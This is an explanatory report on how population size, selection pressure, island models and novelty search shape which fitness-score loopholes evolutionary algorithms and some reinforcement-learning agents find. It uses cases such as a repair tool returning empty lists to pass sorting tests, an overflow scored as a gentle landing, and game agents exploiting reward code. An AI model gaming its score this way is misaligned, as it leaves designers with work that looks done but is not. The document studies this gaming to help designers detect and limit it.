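# How population size, diversity and novelty search affect which loopholes evolutionary algorithms find

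## Evolutionary search, fitness scores and loopholes

An evolutionary algorithm is a search method modelled on natural selection. It scores a set of candidate solutions to a problem, builds new candidates from the better ones, and repeats this until a candidate is good enough or the computing time runs out. Engineers have used such algorithms to design lenses, control walking robots and repair faulty software. The score guides the search, and researchers have long known that these searches often produce candidates that score very well by means the designer would have rejected at once. They know less about how this depends on the number of candidates the algorithm keeps, how strongly it prefers the top scorers, and whether it protects variety or rewards candidates for being new.

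### The evolutionary loop

GenProg, a tool that repairs bugs in programs, is a clear example of the loop. Its user supplies a faulty program and a set of tests, at least one of which the program fails. Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), who built the tool, describe how its search works in *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*.

The search works on a population of altered versions of the faulty program. A fitness function gives each version a score. GenProg uses a simple one that counts the tests a version passes. During selection, versions with higher scores are more likely to become parents, and selection pressure is how strongly the odds favour them. The algorithm then copies the parents and alters the copies. Mutation makes a small random change, which in GenProg means deleting, copying or moving code that is already in the program. Crossover combines pieces of two parents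 into a child. The children form the next generation, and the process repeats until some version passes every test.

No step in this loop refers to what the program is for. Whatever the designer wants has to get in through the score.

### Why a fitness score is a proxy

A fitness function measures a proxy, which is something the designer can compute and hopes will rise and fall with the real goal. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a legged robot scored by how far it walks before it falls. The designer wants a stable gait and uses distance as the proxy because it is easy to measure.

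Designers sometimes use a proxy because the goal itself is reached too rarely to reward. A player wins the dungeon game NetHack by bringing an amulet back up from the bottom. A program can easily detect a win, but a learning agent that almost never wins gets nothing to learn from, so researchers usually train agents on the game's running score instead. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, report that many high-scoring agents in a 2021 competition stayed on the early levels and killed monsters for points. In other cases, designers use a proxy because nobody can write the goal down in full. Le Goues and colleagues call tests "proxies for correctness specifications" and add that one can always construct a program that satisfies a partial specification and fails the complete one. If so, adding tests reduces the problem but can't eliminate it unless the specification becomes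 complete.

The general pattern is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. It is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

### The sorting program

MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort. The tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list has no numbers out of order.

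In this case, the loophole is the flaw in the test, which checked that the output was in order but not that it contained the input numbers. The exploit is the program that used this loophole to score well by returning an empty list. An honest solution would have been a program that returned all the numbers in ascending order. The exploit and the honest solution get the same marks on these tests, so they can't be distinguished by score alone. A loophole can also be in a simulator or in the scoring software. Calling the program an exploit does not imply intention. Random edits produced it, and the fitness function gave it full marks.

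Lehman and colleagues remark that using a loophole is often "functionally simpler" than doing the task. That probably explains why the search produced this loophole instead of a proper repair, since a very small edit can make a program skip its work.

Weimer (2013), in *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*, gives the GenProg developers' account of this case and similar ones. On a small web server with five tests and one security hole, GenProg closed the hole by removing the server's ability to receive posted data. Adding a sixth test led to a good repair, and more tests also improved the sorting repair. When tests limited processor time to catch endless loops, GenProg produced programs that slept forever and so used none. Weimer recommends checking whether an empty program, an infinite loop or a program that always crashes could pass any of the tests.

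### How far the anecdotes go

The best-known evidence that evolutionary searches exploit loopholes in their fitness scores is a collection of stories by Lehman and colleagues. They asked for submissions on the field's mailing lists, received 90 and picked 32 for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. The stories cover the work of more than 50 researchers. Some describe exploits, while others describe legitimate solutions that were better than anyone expected or parallels with biology.

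A collection like this can't show how often exploits occur, because nobody submits the runs where nothing odd happened. Neither account of the sorting case gives the number of runs or compares population sizes. Ordinary papers have the opposite bias. Lehman and colleagues point out that these papers report the final, successful experiment and so omit the exploits that came before it. They believe that a mismatch between what researchers meant to select and what they did select is likely the most common surprise in the field, but this is the judgement of experienced people, and they leave a survey to future work. The sequel by Dharna and colleagues, with 26 stories from across machine learning, can't give a rate either. The anecdotes are still good evidence that exploits exist and of how particular ones worked.

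In program repair, GenProg's makers reported patches for 55 of 105 bugs, counting a patch if the program then passed its tests. Other researchers later accepted the patches for only 2 of the 105 bugs as correct. *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs in Java* (2018) attributes the difference to underspecified bugs and possible subjectivity in the checking. In its own experiment, a reimplementation of GenProg correctly repaired 5 of 224 bugs. Le Goues and colleagues object that comparing each patch with the developer's fix is probably too strict, because a patch can differ from that fix and still behave identically in practice. The other 53 patches are therefore not all exploits. Still, the drop from 55 to 2 is large, and it fits the observation in *Can defects be fixed with weak test suites?* (2017), drawn from two earlier studies, that incorrect patches often far outnumber correct ones among those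 that pass every test.

### Local optima and deceptive scores

A search can also fail without any loophole, by getting stuck at a local optimum. This is a candidate that scores better than all its close variants but much worse than some more distant one. A search that accepts only improvements will stop there. Escaping may require accepting lower scores for a while, as an experiment by Richard Lenski and colleagues showed. They evolved self-copying programs, and about half the populations acquired the ability to tell whether two numbers are equal. In several of these populations, the lineage that led to the ability included harmful mutations, two of which cut fitness by half.

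A fitness function is deceptive when rising scores lead the search away from the goal, and exploits can make a function deceptive. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that OpenAI researchers trained to play the building game Minecraft by reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method. Because of a glitch in the game's recipe book, an item could appear in the player's inventory without the player having made it, and the reward function still counted the item. The agent collected its reward for a crafting table this way, but it then lacked the real table it needed to make a pickaxe and the better tools that follow. Another version of the agent, which the researchers had first trained on only the opening minutes of human play, did not develop this habit. An exploit can therefore be a local optimum that keeps a search from reaching the intended solution, and whether the search gets stuck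 there may depend on where it starts and how it explores.

### Five meanings of "more gaming"

Suppose someone changes a setting and asks whether the search now games its score more. The answer depends on what one counts.

Incidence is whether a search finds any exploit; over repeated runs, it is the share of runs that find one. Prevalence is the share of the population that consists of exploits. It usually grows as an exploit is copied, but it can also jump. For example, in one GenProg experiment, a single version deleted the files that held the right answers. With no answers to compare against, the scoring program gave perfect scores to that version and every other version.

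Variety is the number of distinct exploits. A team at the University of Freiburg ran an evolutionary algorithm on the arcade game Q\*bert and found two, each using a different bug, one of which even developers of the game hadn't known about. The gap is the difference between a candidate's score and its performance on the real goal. It was enormous when Robert Feldt evolved control software for braking aircraft on a carrier deck. Some candidates applied so much force that the simulator's number overflowed to zero, which counted as a perfectly gentle landing. It also matters which solution the search returns, because designers usually take only one, and an exploit elsewhere in the population may do them no harm.

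These five can move in opposite directions. Suppose a test for sorting programs uses eleven lists, each with several numbers. On ten lists it checks only that the output is in order, and on the eleventh it compares the output with the right answer. A program gets a point for each list it passes, and its true quality is the number of lists it sorts correctly. A correct program scores 11 and sorts all 11. A program that always returns an empty list scores 10 and sorts none, so its gap is 10. Another program drops every number smaller than the last one it kept. It also scores 10, but four of the ten lists are already in order and it returns those correctly, so its gap is 6.

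As an illustration, two searches each run ten times on this test, with 100 programs in the population. The narrow search, which has strong selection pressure, stalls on slight improvements to the original program in six runs. In the other four, it finds the number-dropping program, which takes over nearly the whole population. The broad search protects unusual programs. In every run, it finds both of these exploits and two more, one that returns only the first number and one that returns the first number repeatedly. It gives each exploit a few places in the population and goes on to find the legitimate solution.

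| Measure | Narrow search | Broad search |
|---|---|---|
| Incidence: runs with any exploit | 4 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Prevalence: exploits in the final population of such a run | 95 of 100 | 8 of 100 |
| Variety: distinct exploits in such a run | 1 | 4 |
| Largest gap | 6 | 10 |
| Runs that return an exploit | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The broad search games the fitness score more when gaming is measured by incidence, variety or gap, and less when it is measured by prevalence or by what the search returns. The numbers are made up, so they don't show which pattern is usual in real searches.

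### Two claims about search and gaming

One natural view is that more search means more gaming, where "more search" means that the algorithm scores more candidates, through a larger population or more generations. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Exploits lie within reach: mutation and crossover can get to at least some of them from the starting population.
2. More search raises the chance of reaching one.
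3. Selection favours an exploit once the search has reached it, because it scores well.
4. Nothing filters it out: no further test, and no person looking at the results, removes it before the search ends.

Another NetHack case in Dharna and colleagues could support this view. Agents had to find a character called the Oracle, deep in the dungeon, and those trained with a new method called Motif succeeded 40% of the time. They mostly stayed on the first level, where they ate a monster that causes hallucinations and waited until a nearby creature took on the Oracle's appearance, which the scoring code accepted. Earlier methods had not found this exploit, and Motif's inventors suspected that Motif was a more powerful search method.

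But Motif also explored differently, because it took its sense of progress from a language model, and so the case serves a rival claim equally well: that a changed search games differently. This argument needs only two premises:

1. A search can exploit only what it visits. A loophole that no candidate ever triggers has no effect on any score.
2. Exploration settings change what the search visits. Population size and selection pressure do this, and so do novelty search, which rewards candidates for behaving unlike earlier ones, and MAP-Elites, which keeps the best candidate of each kind of behaviour.

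A search is also more likely to find a behaviour if a larger share of the possible candidates produce it. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved small robots to drive towards a light and expected them to steer smoothly, as a well-known textbook design does. Many of the robots reached the light by spinning instead. An extremely large part of the space of candidates produced spinning, and only a tiny part produced the textbook steering. Spinning was a legitimate and robust solution, but the same effect applies to exploits.

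The two claims are compatible. In the argument for more gaming, premises 1 and 2 concern incidence, premise 3 concerns prevalence, and premise 4 concerns the solution that the search returns. That argument does not involve variety or gap. The argument for different gaming concerns which exploits appear, and it does not imply that there will be more or fewer of them.

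## Population size and the chance of finding a rare exploit

The claim that more search means more gaming is easiest to check on a search that doesn't evolve at all. Suppose a program produces candidates at random, each independently of the others, and each has the same probability p of being an exploit. One candidate fails to be an exploit with probability 1 − p, and n candidates all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one of them is an exploit is therefore

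1 − (1 − p)^n

If p, the chance that a random candidate is an exploit, is 1 in 100,000, then a random first generation of 100 candidates has a 0.1% chance of containing an exploit, one of 10,000 has a 9.5% chance, and one of 100,000 has a 63% chance. Generations of 100,000 contain one exploit on average, but some contain two or more, and 37% contain none. It takes about 300,000 candidates to raise the chance to 95%.

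If every candidate comes from the same fixed distribution, the chance of finding the exploit depends only on the total number of candidates, n. A thousand generations of 100 candidates and ten generations of 10,000 both give a 63% chance. Incidence and variety both rise with n. If three exploits have probabilities of 1 in 100, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, a search of 10,000 candidates finds 1.6 of them on average and a search of a million finds 2.6. Prevalence doesn't rise, because nothing copies the exploits, so they make up the same small share of the candidates on average.

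The formula also gives a reason to distrust small trial runs. If p is 1 in 100,000, a trial of 10,000 random candidates has a 90% chance of containing no exploit, but a full run of a million would almost certainly contain at least one.

### Why evolution breaks the formula

In an evolutionary algorithm, children resemble their parents, so the candidates aren't independent. Selection also changes who the parents are, so p changes from one generation to the next. Write N for the population size, p1 for the chance that a candidate in the first generation is an exploit, p2 for the same chance in the second, and so on. After G generations the chance of having found an exploit is

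1 − (1 − p1)^N × (1 − p2)^N × … × (1 − pG)^N

where each p depends on which candidates the search has kept up to then.

These values can change a lot. Many evolutionary algorithms represent a candidate as a string of bits and mutate it by flipping each bit with a small probability, often one divided by the string's length. Suppose the string has 100 bits and the exploit is one particular string. If the parent differs from it in one bit, a child has a 1 in 270 chance of being the exploit. If the parent differs in two bits, the chance is about 1 in 27,000, and for three bits it is about 1 in 2.7 million. A random string has a chance of 1 in 2^100. Selection therefore changes the chance by a factor of about a hundred for each bit it moves the parent towards or away from the exploit.

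Under these conditions, how a search divides its 100,000 evaluations does matter. Suppose the exploit is fifty single-bit changes away from the starting candidate and each change raises the score. A thousand generations of 100 leave plenty of time to make the changes one after another. Ten generations of 10,000 would need about five helpful changes in the same child each time, which soon becomes very rare. Now suppose the exploit is only two bits from the start, neither change helps by itself, and selection is about to pull the population elsewhere. The first generation of children is then the best opportunity to find the exploit. A generation of 10,000 has a 31% chance of containing it, compared with 0.4% for a generation of 100.

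A larger population helps most with finding exploits that are improbable but only a few steps away, while more generations help most with exploits that require a long chain of improvements. If the total number of evaluations is fixed, increasing the population size leaves fewer generations, which makes the first kind of exploit more likely to be found and the second kind less likely.

### Supply, decision and the gambler's ruin

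Researchers have worked out how large a population should be for genetic algorithms, a well-studied kind of evolutionary algorithm that relies heavily on crossover. Their work, like the other research in this section, is about good solutions in general, not exploits specifically, so applying it to exploits is an inference. The inference has some basis, since selection depends only on scores. An exploit and a legitimate solution with the same score should fare the same if they are equally easy to reach.

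Lobo (2011), in *Idealized Dynamic Population Sizing for Uniformly Scaled Problems*, explains the theory for an idealised case. A candidate is a string of m sections of k bits each, and its score is the sum of its sections' scores. Each section has 2^k possible settings, one of which, called a building block, is better than all the others. There is no mutation, and crossover neither creates nor breaks building blocks, so the first generation must already contain every building block the search needs.

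First, the initial population needs to contain copies of the building block. A random section of k bits matches a given building block with probability 1/2^k, so a first generation of N random candidates contains N/2^k copies on average. With 100 candidates, a 4-bit building block starts with about 6 copies. A 10-bit building block starts with 0.1 copies on average, so about nine out of ten such populations don't contain it at all.

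An exploit's size affects the chance of finding it much less than whether each of its parts raises fitness by itself. If an exploit has k parts that raise fitness only together, and each part has two options, it resembles a building block of k bits. Each additional part halves the expected number of copies in the first generation. At 17 parts, the probability that a random individual contains the exploit is about 1 in 131,000, close to that of the rare exploit in the example above. If each part raises fitness by itself, the exploit is in effect k separate building blocks of one bit each, and about half of the first generation contains any given one.

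Supply isn't enough, because selection can choose wrongly. It compares whole candidates, so a candidate with the building block can lose to one without it that happens to be better elsewhere. Goldberg, Deb and Clark (1992), in *Genetic Algorithms, Noise, and the Sizing of Populations*, call this collateral noise. In Lobo's account of their model, the building block wins a single contest against its closest competitor with probability

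w = Φ( d / (σ × √(2(m − 1))) )

Here d is the difference in score between the two settings, σ is the standard deviation of the score that one section contributes, and m − 1 is the number of other sections adding noise. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a signal-to-noise ratio into a probability. If d is tiny compared with the noise, w is barely above one half and selection is nearly random.

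Harik and colleagues later combined supply and decision by treating the number of copies as a gambler's money. The gambler starts with x copies, where x = N/2^k. Each contest wins a copy with probability w or loses one with probability 1 − w. Play ends when the building block has disappeared or when all N candidates have it. With r standing for (1 − w)/w, the chance of success is

(1 − r^x) / (1 − r^N)

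Lobo gives an example in which a building block has only a 51% chance of winning each contest, and half of the population starts with it. A population of 10 ends up with the building block 55% of the time, and a population of 1,000 almost always does, because a small advantage has more effect over many contests than over a few.

Solving for the population size gives

N = −2^(k−1) × ln(α) × σ × √(π(m − 1)) / d

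where α is the risk of losing the building block that the user will accept. Take ten sections, a difference d equal to σ, and a risk of 10%. A 4-bit building block then needs a population of about 98, and a 10-bit one needs about 6,300.

How much an exploit raises the score determines which requirement is harder to meet. The aircraft-landing exploit earned the maximum score. With an advantage that large, w is close to 1, and even a single copy will probably spread. The main obstacle is then supply, and 3 × 2^k random candidates are enough for a 95% chance of starting with at least one copy. An exploit that raises the score only slightly may be present from the start and still disappear from a small population by chance. Lobo also points out that w rises during a run, because the candidates become more alike and the noise falls. A slight exploit that survives the early generations is therefore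 less likely to be lost later.

Goldberg, Deb and Clark describe their sizing equation as giving a rough boundary. With a population below that size, the algorithm makes many wrong decisions, and the result depends largely on chance or on later repair by mutation. With a larger population, the algorithm reliably picks out the good building blocks. "Good" in this theory means high-scoring, so a larger population makes the algorithm select more reliably whichever scores higher, the exploit or the intended solution.

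Lobo says that the theory's conditions are rarely met in practice, and most real searches use mutation, which can supply a missing part later. *Population Sizing for Genetic Programming Based Upon Decision Making* (Sastry, O'Reilly and Goldberg, 2005) extends the decision model to evolved programs, which are closer to the sorting example.

### Exploits behind a fitness valley

When a search uses mutation, its chance of finding an exploit depends on the path to the exploit as well as its rarity. A one-step exploit is a single mutation away from a candidate the search already keeps. GenProg's program that returned an empty list was probably a one-step exploit or close to it. Other exploits need several mutations, which the search can accumulate one at a time if each raises the score. If the first mutation lowers the score and only the combination raises it, the search has to cross what biologists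 call a fitness valley.

The aircraft-landing exploit could lie behind such a valley. If moderately larger forces make the landing worse, a lineage that changes by small mutations has to pass through bad landings before it reaches a force large enough to cause the overflow.

*The rate at which asexual populations cross fitness valleys*, by Weissman, Desai and colleagues (2009), gives a general theory of how populations without crossover cross these valleys. *Accessibility percolation in random fitness landscapes* (2019) describes the two main routes. In a small population, a harmful mutation can spread to everyone by luck (genetic drift), so the whole population moves down into the valley and climbs out from there. In a larger population, most candidates never enter the valley. A few carriers of the harmful mutation survive for a short time, and one of their descendants gets the second mutation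 needed to cross before they die out. This is called stochastic tunnelling.

Ochs and Desai (2014), in *The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations*, give formulas for both. A new mutation that changes fitness by s spreads to the whole population with probability

(1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns))

A mutation that reduces fitness by 5% (s = −0.05) has a 6% chance of spreading through an entire population of 10, but only about a 1 in 200,000 chance in a population of 100. In tunnelling, by contrast, new carriers of the harmful mutation appear at a rate proportional to the population size N, and each carrier's chance of leading to the successful combination hardly depends on N.

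The table applies their formulas to a made-up exploit. The first mutation lowers fitness by 5%, but the combination raises it to 20% above the original. Each mutation occurs in 1 of 10,000 copies, and no other improvement is available.

| Population size | Average generations to cross | Candidates produced | Main route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25,000 | 250,000 | Everyone takes the harmful step |
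| 100 | 126,000 | 12.6 million | Tunnelling |
| 1,000 | 12,600 | 12.6 million | Tunnelling |

The population of 100 is the slowest because it is too large for drift to carry it into the valley and too small to produce many carriers. The two larger populations need the same number of candidates to find the exploit, just as they would in random sampling, while the population of 10 needs about a fiftieth as many.

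Real searches usually have other improvements available, so Ochs and Desai modelled a population that could either gain a single mutation that helps at once or cross a fitness valley to a higher peak. Taking one path ruled out the other. They compared their formulas with simulations of 1,000 trials per setting, and the effect of population size again changed direction. Intermediate populations were the most likely to take the immediate improvement, even if it led to a dead end, while smaller and larger ones crossed the valley more often.

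No population size is safest against gaming in both cases, because the effect of size depends on where the exploit is. If the immediate improvement is legitimate and the exploit lies behind the valley, an intermediate population is the least likely to find the exploit. If the immediate improvement is an easy exploit and the intended solution lies behind the valley, an intermediate population is the most likely to get stuck on the exploit. The Minecraft agent that collected its reward without a real crafting table seems to have been in a situation like the second, although it learned by a different method.

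The small-population advantage also depends on the algorithm being able to lose its best candidates, as a biological population can. Many engineering algorithms always keep the top scorers, so a small population can't drift into the valley. If the population is full of better candidates, selection removes each harmful intermediate as soon as it appears, and both mutations then have to occur in the same child. In the 100-bit example above, that was a hundred times less likely than making one.

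Weissman, Feldman and Fisher (2010), in *The Rate of Fitness-Valley Crossing in Sexual Populations*, found that a little recombination, the biological counterpart of crossover, can shorten the crossing time by up to several orders of magnitude because it joins mutations that arose in different individuals. Frequent recombination breaks these combinations up, and if selection against the intermediates is also substantial, the crossing time in large populations grows exponentially with population size. With heavy crossover, a large population could then be practically unable to find a two-part exploit that it would find by mutation alone.

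Dividing a large population into groups is one way to keep the advantage of small populations. Bitbol and Schwab (2014), in *Quantifying the Role of Population Subdivision in Evolution on Rugged Fitness Landscapes*, studied groups connected by migration, where the first group to cross a fitness valley can pass its discovery to the rest. They found that subdivision speeds up the crossing significantly only if each group is small enough for harmful mutations to spread through all of it.

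### Two routes to complexity in digital organisms

*Different Evolutionary Paths to Complexity for Small and Large Populations* (LaBar and Adami, 2016) provides the best experimental comparison. LaBar and Adami used Avida, a system in which small computer programs copy themselves, with occasional errors, and compete for processor time. A program gets more time, and so reproduces faster, if it can perform any of nine logical operations on numbers it receives. They counted the operations that the fittest program in each population could perform at the end, and called these its traits.

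The experiment used 100 populations at each of four main sizes (10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000) and also included eight sizes between 20 and 90. Each run was planned to last 250,000 generations and started from a program of 15 instructions, the minimum it needed to copy itself, so new abilities required a longer program.

The smallest and the largest populations evolved the longest programs, with medians of 35 instructions at size 10 and 36 at size 10,000. Populations of about 50 evolved the shortest. The median number of traits was four at size 10, one at sizes 1,000 and 10,000, and zero at all the others.

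The smallest and largest populations had reached similar program lengths in different ways. LaBar and Adami traced the ancestry of each winning program. In small populations, many of the lasting insertions had been slightly harmful when they appeared and had spread through drift. Large populations had mostly kept insertions that were beneficial at once. These were rare, but large populations produced enough mutants to find them, so they did not need to cross a fitness valley.

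Further experiments tested the explanation. Longer programs collect more mutations per copy, which alone could have sped up evolution in the small populations. When the mutation rate per program was held constant, the median for populations of 10 fell from four traits to two, still higher than at any other size. Small and large populations also still did best when the inserted instructions were blanks that could do nothing until a later mutation changed them. Making deletions nine times as common as insertions removed the small populations' advantage, and only the largest populations then had a median above zero.

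Of the 100 populations of size 10, 47 went extinct after harmful mutations built up, compared with one at size 20 and none at size 30 or above. LaBar and Adami left the extinct populations out of their statistics, which makes the smallest size look more successful than it was. If extinct populations counted as having no traits at the end, the median at size 10 would depend on the three or four least successful survivors. On the other hand, all the runs lasted the same number of generations, so larger populations had more births. A population of 10 produced about 2.5 million offspring, and one of 10,000 produced about 2.5 billion. For the computing effort of one population of 10,000, a researcher could run a thousand populations of 10, though nearly half of them would go extinct.

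If exploits behave like Avida's traits, small and large populations might find complicated exploits about equally often, but find different ones. Small populations would tend to find exploits that first require useless or harmful mutations, while large populations would tend to find those that depend on a rare but immediately beneficial mutation. Avida replaces programs without regard to their fitness, which allows a lot of drift. An algorithm that always keeps its top scorers would probably not give small populations the same advantage.

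### A proof that a larger population can be worse

In the valley models, a very large population eventually does well. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2012) proved in *A Large Population Size Can Be Unhelpful in Evolutionary Algorithms* that this isn't always true. They constructed a problem called TrapZeros, which scores strings of L bits. A string that starts with two 0s gets 2L points, plus a point for each leading 0. A string that starts with two 1s gets only L points, plus a point for each leading 1. But if the run of leading 1s is long enough (about 23 in a 100-bit string), the string gets 3L points, plus a point for each leading 1. The string of all 1s has the highest score, but early in the search, strings that start with 0s score much higher than those that start with 1s.

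The algorithm makes one mutated child from each of N parents and keeps the best N of the 2N candidates. With N = 1, it finds the string of L ones in a reasonable time with a probability of at least about one quarter. If N grows no faster than log L, the guaranteed probability is lower but still large enough for repeated runs to succeed. If N is at least on the order of L/log L, the probability is so small for long strings that no practical number of repeats would help.

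The sampling formula from the start of this section explains why. A random string starts with two zeros with probability 1/4, so the first generation contains at least one such string with probability 1 − (3/4)^N. That is 25% for one candidate, 94% for ten and practically certain for a hundred. These strings outscore nearly everything else, and their descendants fill the population, over a number of generations called the takeover time, before any run of ones has become long enough to raise the score. After that, the search can reach the better region only by flipping many bits at once.

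Suppose the zeros are an exploit and the ones are the intended solution. The larger population will then almost certainly find the exploit, converge on it and return it, while the single candidate has a fair chance of avoiding it. If the roles are reversed, the larger population is more likely to return the intended solution. In both cases, the larger population tends to converge on solutions that are common and score well early.

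Chen and colleagues proved this for one artificial problem and one algorithm without crossover. They expect crossover or larger mutations to help partially, and they cite earlier work by He and Yao in which using a population made an impossibly slow search feasible. The trap also depends on running a single large population. For long strings, if ten separate runs have one candidate each, the chance that at least one reaches the string of all ones is at least 94%. Goldberg's *Using Time Efficiently* compares one large population that converges once with smaller populations that restart several times. In his models, the better choice depends on the structure of the problem. Restarts can also help a designer who is worried about exploits, because separate runs can end in different places. An exploit that has spread through one run's population may be absent from another, which gives the designer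 a result without the exploit for comparison.

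## Selection pressure, takeover and premature convergence

Once a search has produced its first exploit, selection largely decides whether the exploit dies out, stays rare or fills the population. This effect is easiest to calculate for tournament selection, in which the algorithm draws s candidates at random, picks the one with the highest score as a parent, and repeats this until it has as many parents as the population has members. Miller and Goldberg explain in *Genetic Algorithms, Tournament Selection, and the Effects of Noise* that a larger s means stronger selection pressure, because a mediocre candidate seldom beats many competitors.

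### How fast an exploit takes over

Goldberg and Deb (1991), in *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms*, derived the takeover time for several selection rules. For tournament selection, they tracked the share Q of the population that are not copies of the best candidate. One of these wins a tournament only if all s entrants are from that group, so the group's expected share of the next generation is Q^s.

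Suppose that the best candidate is an exploit and that the population of n starts with one copy. After t generations, its expected share is

1 − (1 − 1/n)^(s^t)

Goldberg and Deb count the takeover as complete when only one other candidate is left. This happens after approximately

(ln n + ln ln n) / ln s

generations. In a population of 1,000, that is about 13 generations with tournaments of two and 4.5 with tournaments of seven.

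| Generation | Exploit's share, s = 2 | Exploit's share, s = 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.4% | 5% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 91% |
| 6 | 6% | over 99.9% |
| 8 | 23% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 64% | over 99.9% |
| 12 | 98% | over 99.9% |

The exploit is hard to notice at first and then spreads very quickly. At any population size, it takes about six generations to go from 5% to 95% of the population with s = 2, and about two with the stronger selection of s = 7. With s = 2, a designer who checked every five generations would see the exploit at 3% and then at 64%. With s = 7, it would go from one copy to practically the whole population between two checks. Increasing the population from a thousand candidates to a million only lengthens takeover at s = 2 from 13 generations to 24.

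Tournament selection depends only on how candidates rank, so an exploit that scores one point more than everything else spreads as fast as one that scores a million points more. Proportionate selection picks parents with probabilities proportional to their scores, so exploits with larger leads spread faster. If all the other candidates have the same score, the ratio of exploits to other candidates is multiplied each generation by the exploit's score divided by that shared score. In a population of 1,000, an exploit with five times the usual score takes over in about 9 generations, but one with a 5% advantage needs about 280. Proportionate selection therefore especially favors exploits that inflate the score enormously, which often have the largest gap between score and real performance.

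All these figures describe selection alone. In a real run, mutation and crossover also break some of the copies, so Goldberg and Deb multiply the growth due to selection by the share of copies that survive these changes. With tournaments of two, a rare best candidate has on average two children per generation, so an exploit can spread only if more than half of its children are still exploits. With tournaments of seven, it has about seven children, and only slightly more than one in seven must still be exploits. Strong selection lets a search keep fragile exploits, such as one that depends on an exact number, while weak selection favours those that survive most edits. GenProg's sorting program was probably robust, since a program that returns an empty list will usually still do so after an edit to another line.

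### How a new exploit can disappear

The takeover formula works with averages, but a new exploit is a single candidate, and selection may simply never draw it. With tournaments of two, the number of times it becomes a parent approximately follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 2. The chance of zero is e^(−2), or 13.5%. The exploit can also disappear later, while it still has only a few copies. Its line dies out only if the lines of all its children do, so the overall chance of extinction, q, satisfies

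q = e^(2(q − 1))

A candidate that scores higher than everything else and has two offspring on average still dies out about 20% of the time. This calculation uses a model called a branching process, which Chakraborty and Chakraborty (1997) applied to tournaments of two in *An Analysis of Linear Ranking and Binary Tournament Selection in Genetic Algorithms*.

The chance of loss falls to 6% with tournaments of three and below 0.1% with tournaments of seven. An exploit that isn't yet the best candidate is more likely to be lost. With s = 2, one that outscores three quarters of the population has 1.5 offspring on average, and by the same calculation a 42% chance of dying out even if its rank never falls. A search with weak selection can therefore find the same exploit several times before keeping it.

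Many algorithms prevent this loss by always keeping their best candidate. Rudolph, in *Takeover Times and Probabilities of Non-Generational Selection Rules*, points out that a takeover time makes little sense without this guarantee, because the takeover may never happen. He studied rules that replace one candidate at a time. Under one rule, the better of two random candidates replaces another chosen at random, and the best candidate disappears in almost half of all runs. If the better candidate instead replaces the worse of a second random pair, the chance of loss is only on the order of 1/n.

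Rudolph recommends rules that preserve the best candidate but spread it slowly, since a slow takeover gives the search more time to try alternatives. This works well when the best candidate is an intended solution. When it is an exploit, even one found once by chance, it stays in the population unless another candidate scores higher, although the slow spread still gives intended solutions time to improve.

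Gulayeva, Borrego-Díaz and Sancho-Caparrini (2025), in *Analysis of selection noise in genetic algorithms*, explain that a population under low selection pressure can also lose its variety, through genetic drift. The same thing happens when candidates have equal scores. Suppose 30 programs in a population of 100 exploit the tests by returning an empty list, the other 70 sort correctly, and all of them get full marks. If chance alone changes the proportions, the population will eventually consist of one type, with a 30% probability that it is the exploit.

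### Islands delay takeover

Dividing the population into islands, which are groups connected by migration, slows takeover. In *Growth Curves and Takeover Time in Distributed Evolutionary Algorithms*, Alba and Luque simulated eight islands of 512 candidates each, arranged in a one-way ring. They put a single best candidate on one island and tracked its spread under tournaments of two. At each migration, every island sent eight candidates to the next. They varied the time between migrations from 1 to 64 generations and ran each setting 100 times.

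When migration was frequent, the islands behaved much like one large population. When it was rare, the best candidate's share rose in steps, because the candidate filled one island quickly and then spread no further until the next migration carried it to another. The best candidate needs seven migrations to reach the last island in the ring, so with 64 generations between migrations, a complete takeover requires about 450 generations. Goldberg and Deb's formula gives about 15 generations for an undivided population of the same total size.

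For most of that time, several islands contain no copies of the exploit. They can keep improving honest solutions, and a designer can compare their candidates with those on the affected islands. But the islands only delay the exploit's spread. In Alba and Luque's simulation, an island accepted an immigrant if it scored higher than the island's worst member, which a high-scoring exploit easily does. The user also normally takes the best candidate from all the islands, so the search still returns the exploit if it has the highest score. Other methods, such as fitness sharing, try to prevent takeover altogether by penalising candidates that resemble many others.

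### Premature convergence can help or hurt

Premature convergence means the population loses its variety before the search has found a good solution. Goldberg and Deb suspected this problem in Genitor, an algorithm that always replaces its worst member. While the best candidate is rare, its number of copies in Genitor grows by a factor of 2.7 to 7.4 per generation, depending on the settings. Goldberg and Deb thought this rapid growth explained why Genitor's developer had turned to large populations and multiple populations. One remedy they suggest is to start with weak selection and strengthen it gradually.

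The problem also affects newer systems in which a large language model (LLM) writes the candidates. In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026) say such a search can settle on an early high scorer and leave other promising directions unexplored. They say AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's program-search system, and OpenEvolve, an open-source reimplementation of it, use islands for this reason. They also warn that one exploit with an inflated score can dominate the choice of parents and spread through the population, so their system does not use a program as a parent if a checking agent has flagged it.

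A search can also converge on an honest local optimum and never reach a better-scoring exploit elsewhere. Suppose an honest solution appears first in a population of 1,000 and begins to take over. Its descendants can't reach the exploit, but each child of any other candidate has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being the exploit. With tournaments of two, the other candidates have about 8,600 children before the honest solution takes over, which gives the search a 58% chance of finding the exploit. With tournaments of seven, they have only about 2,700 children, and the chance falls to 24%.

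If the exploit appears first and the honest solution lies elsewhere in the search space, stronger selection cuts the chance of finding the honest solution by the same amount, from 58% to 24%.

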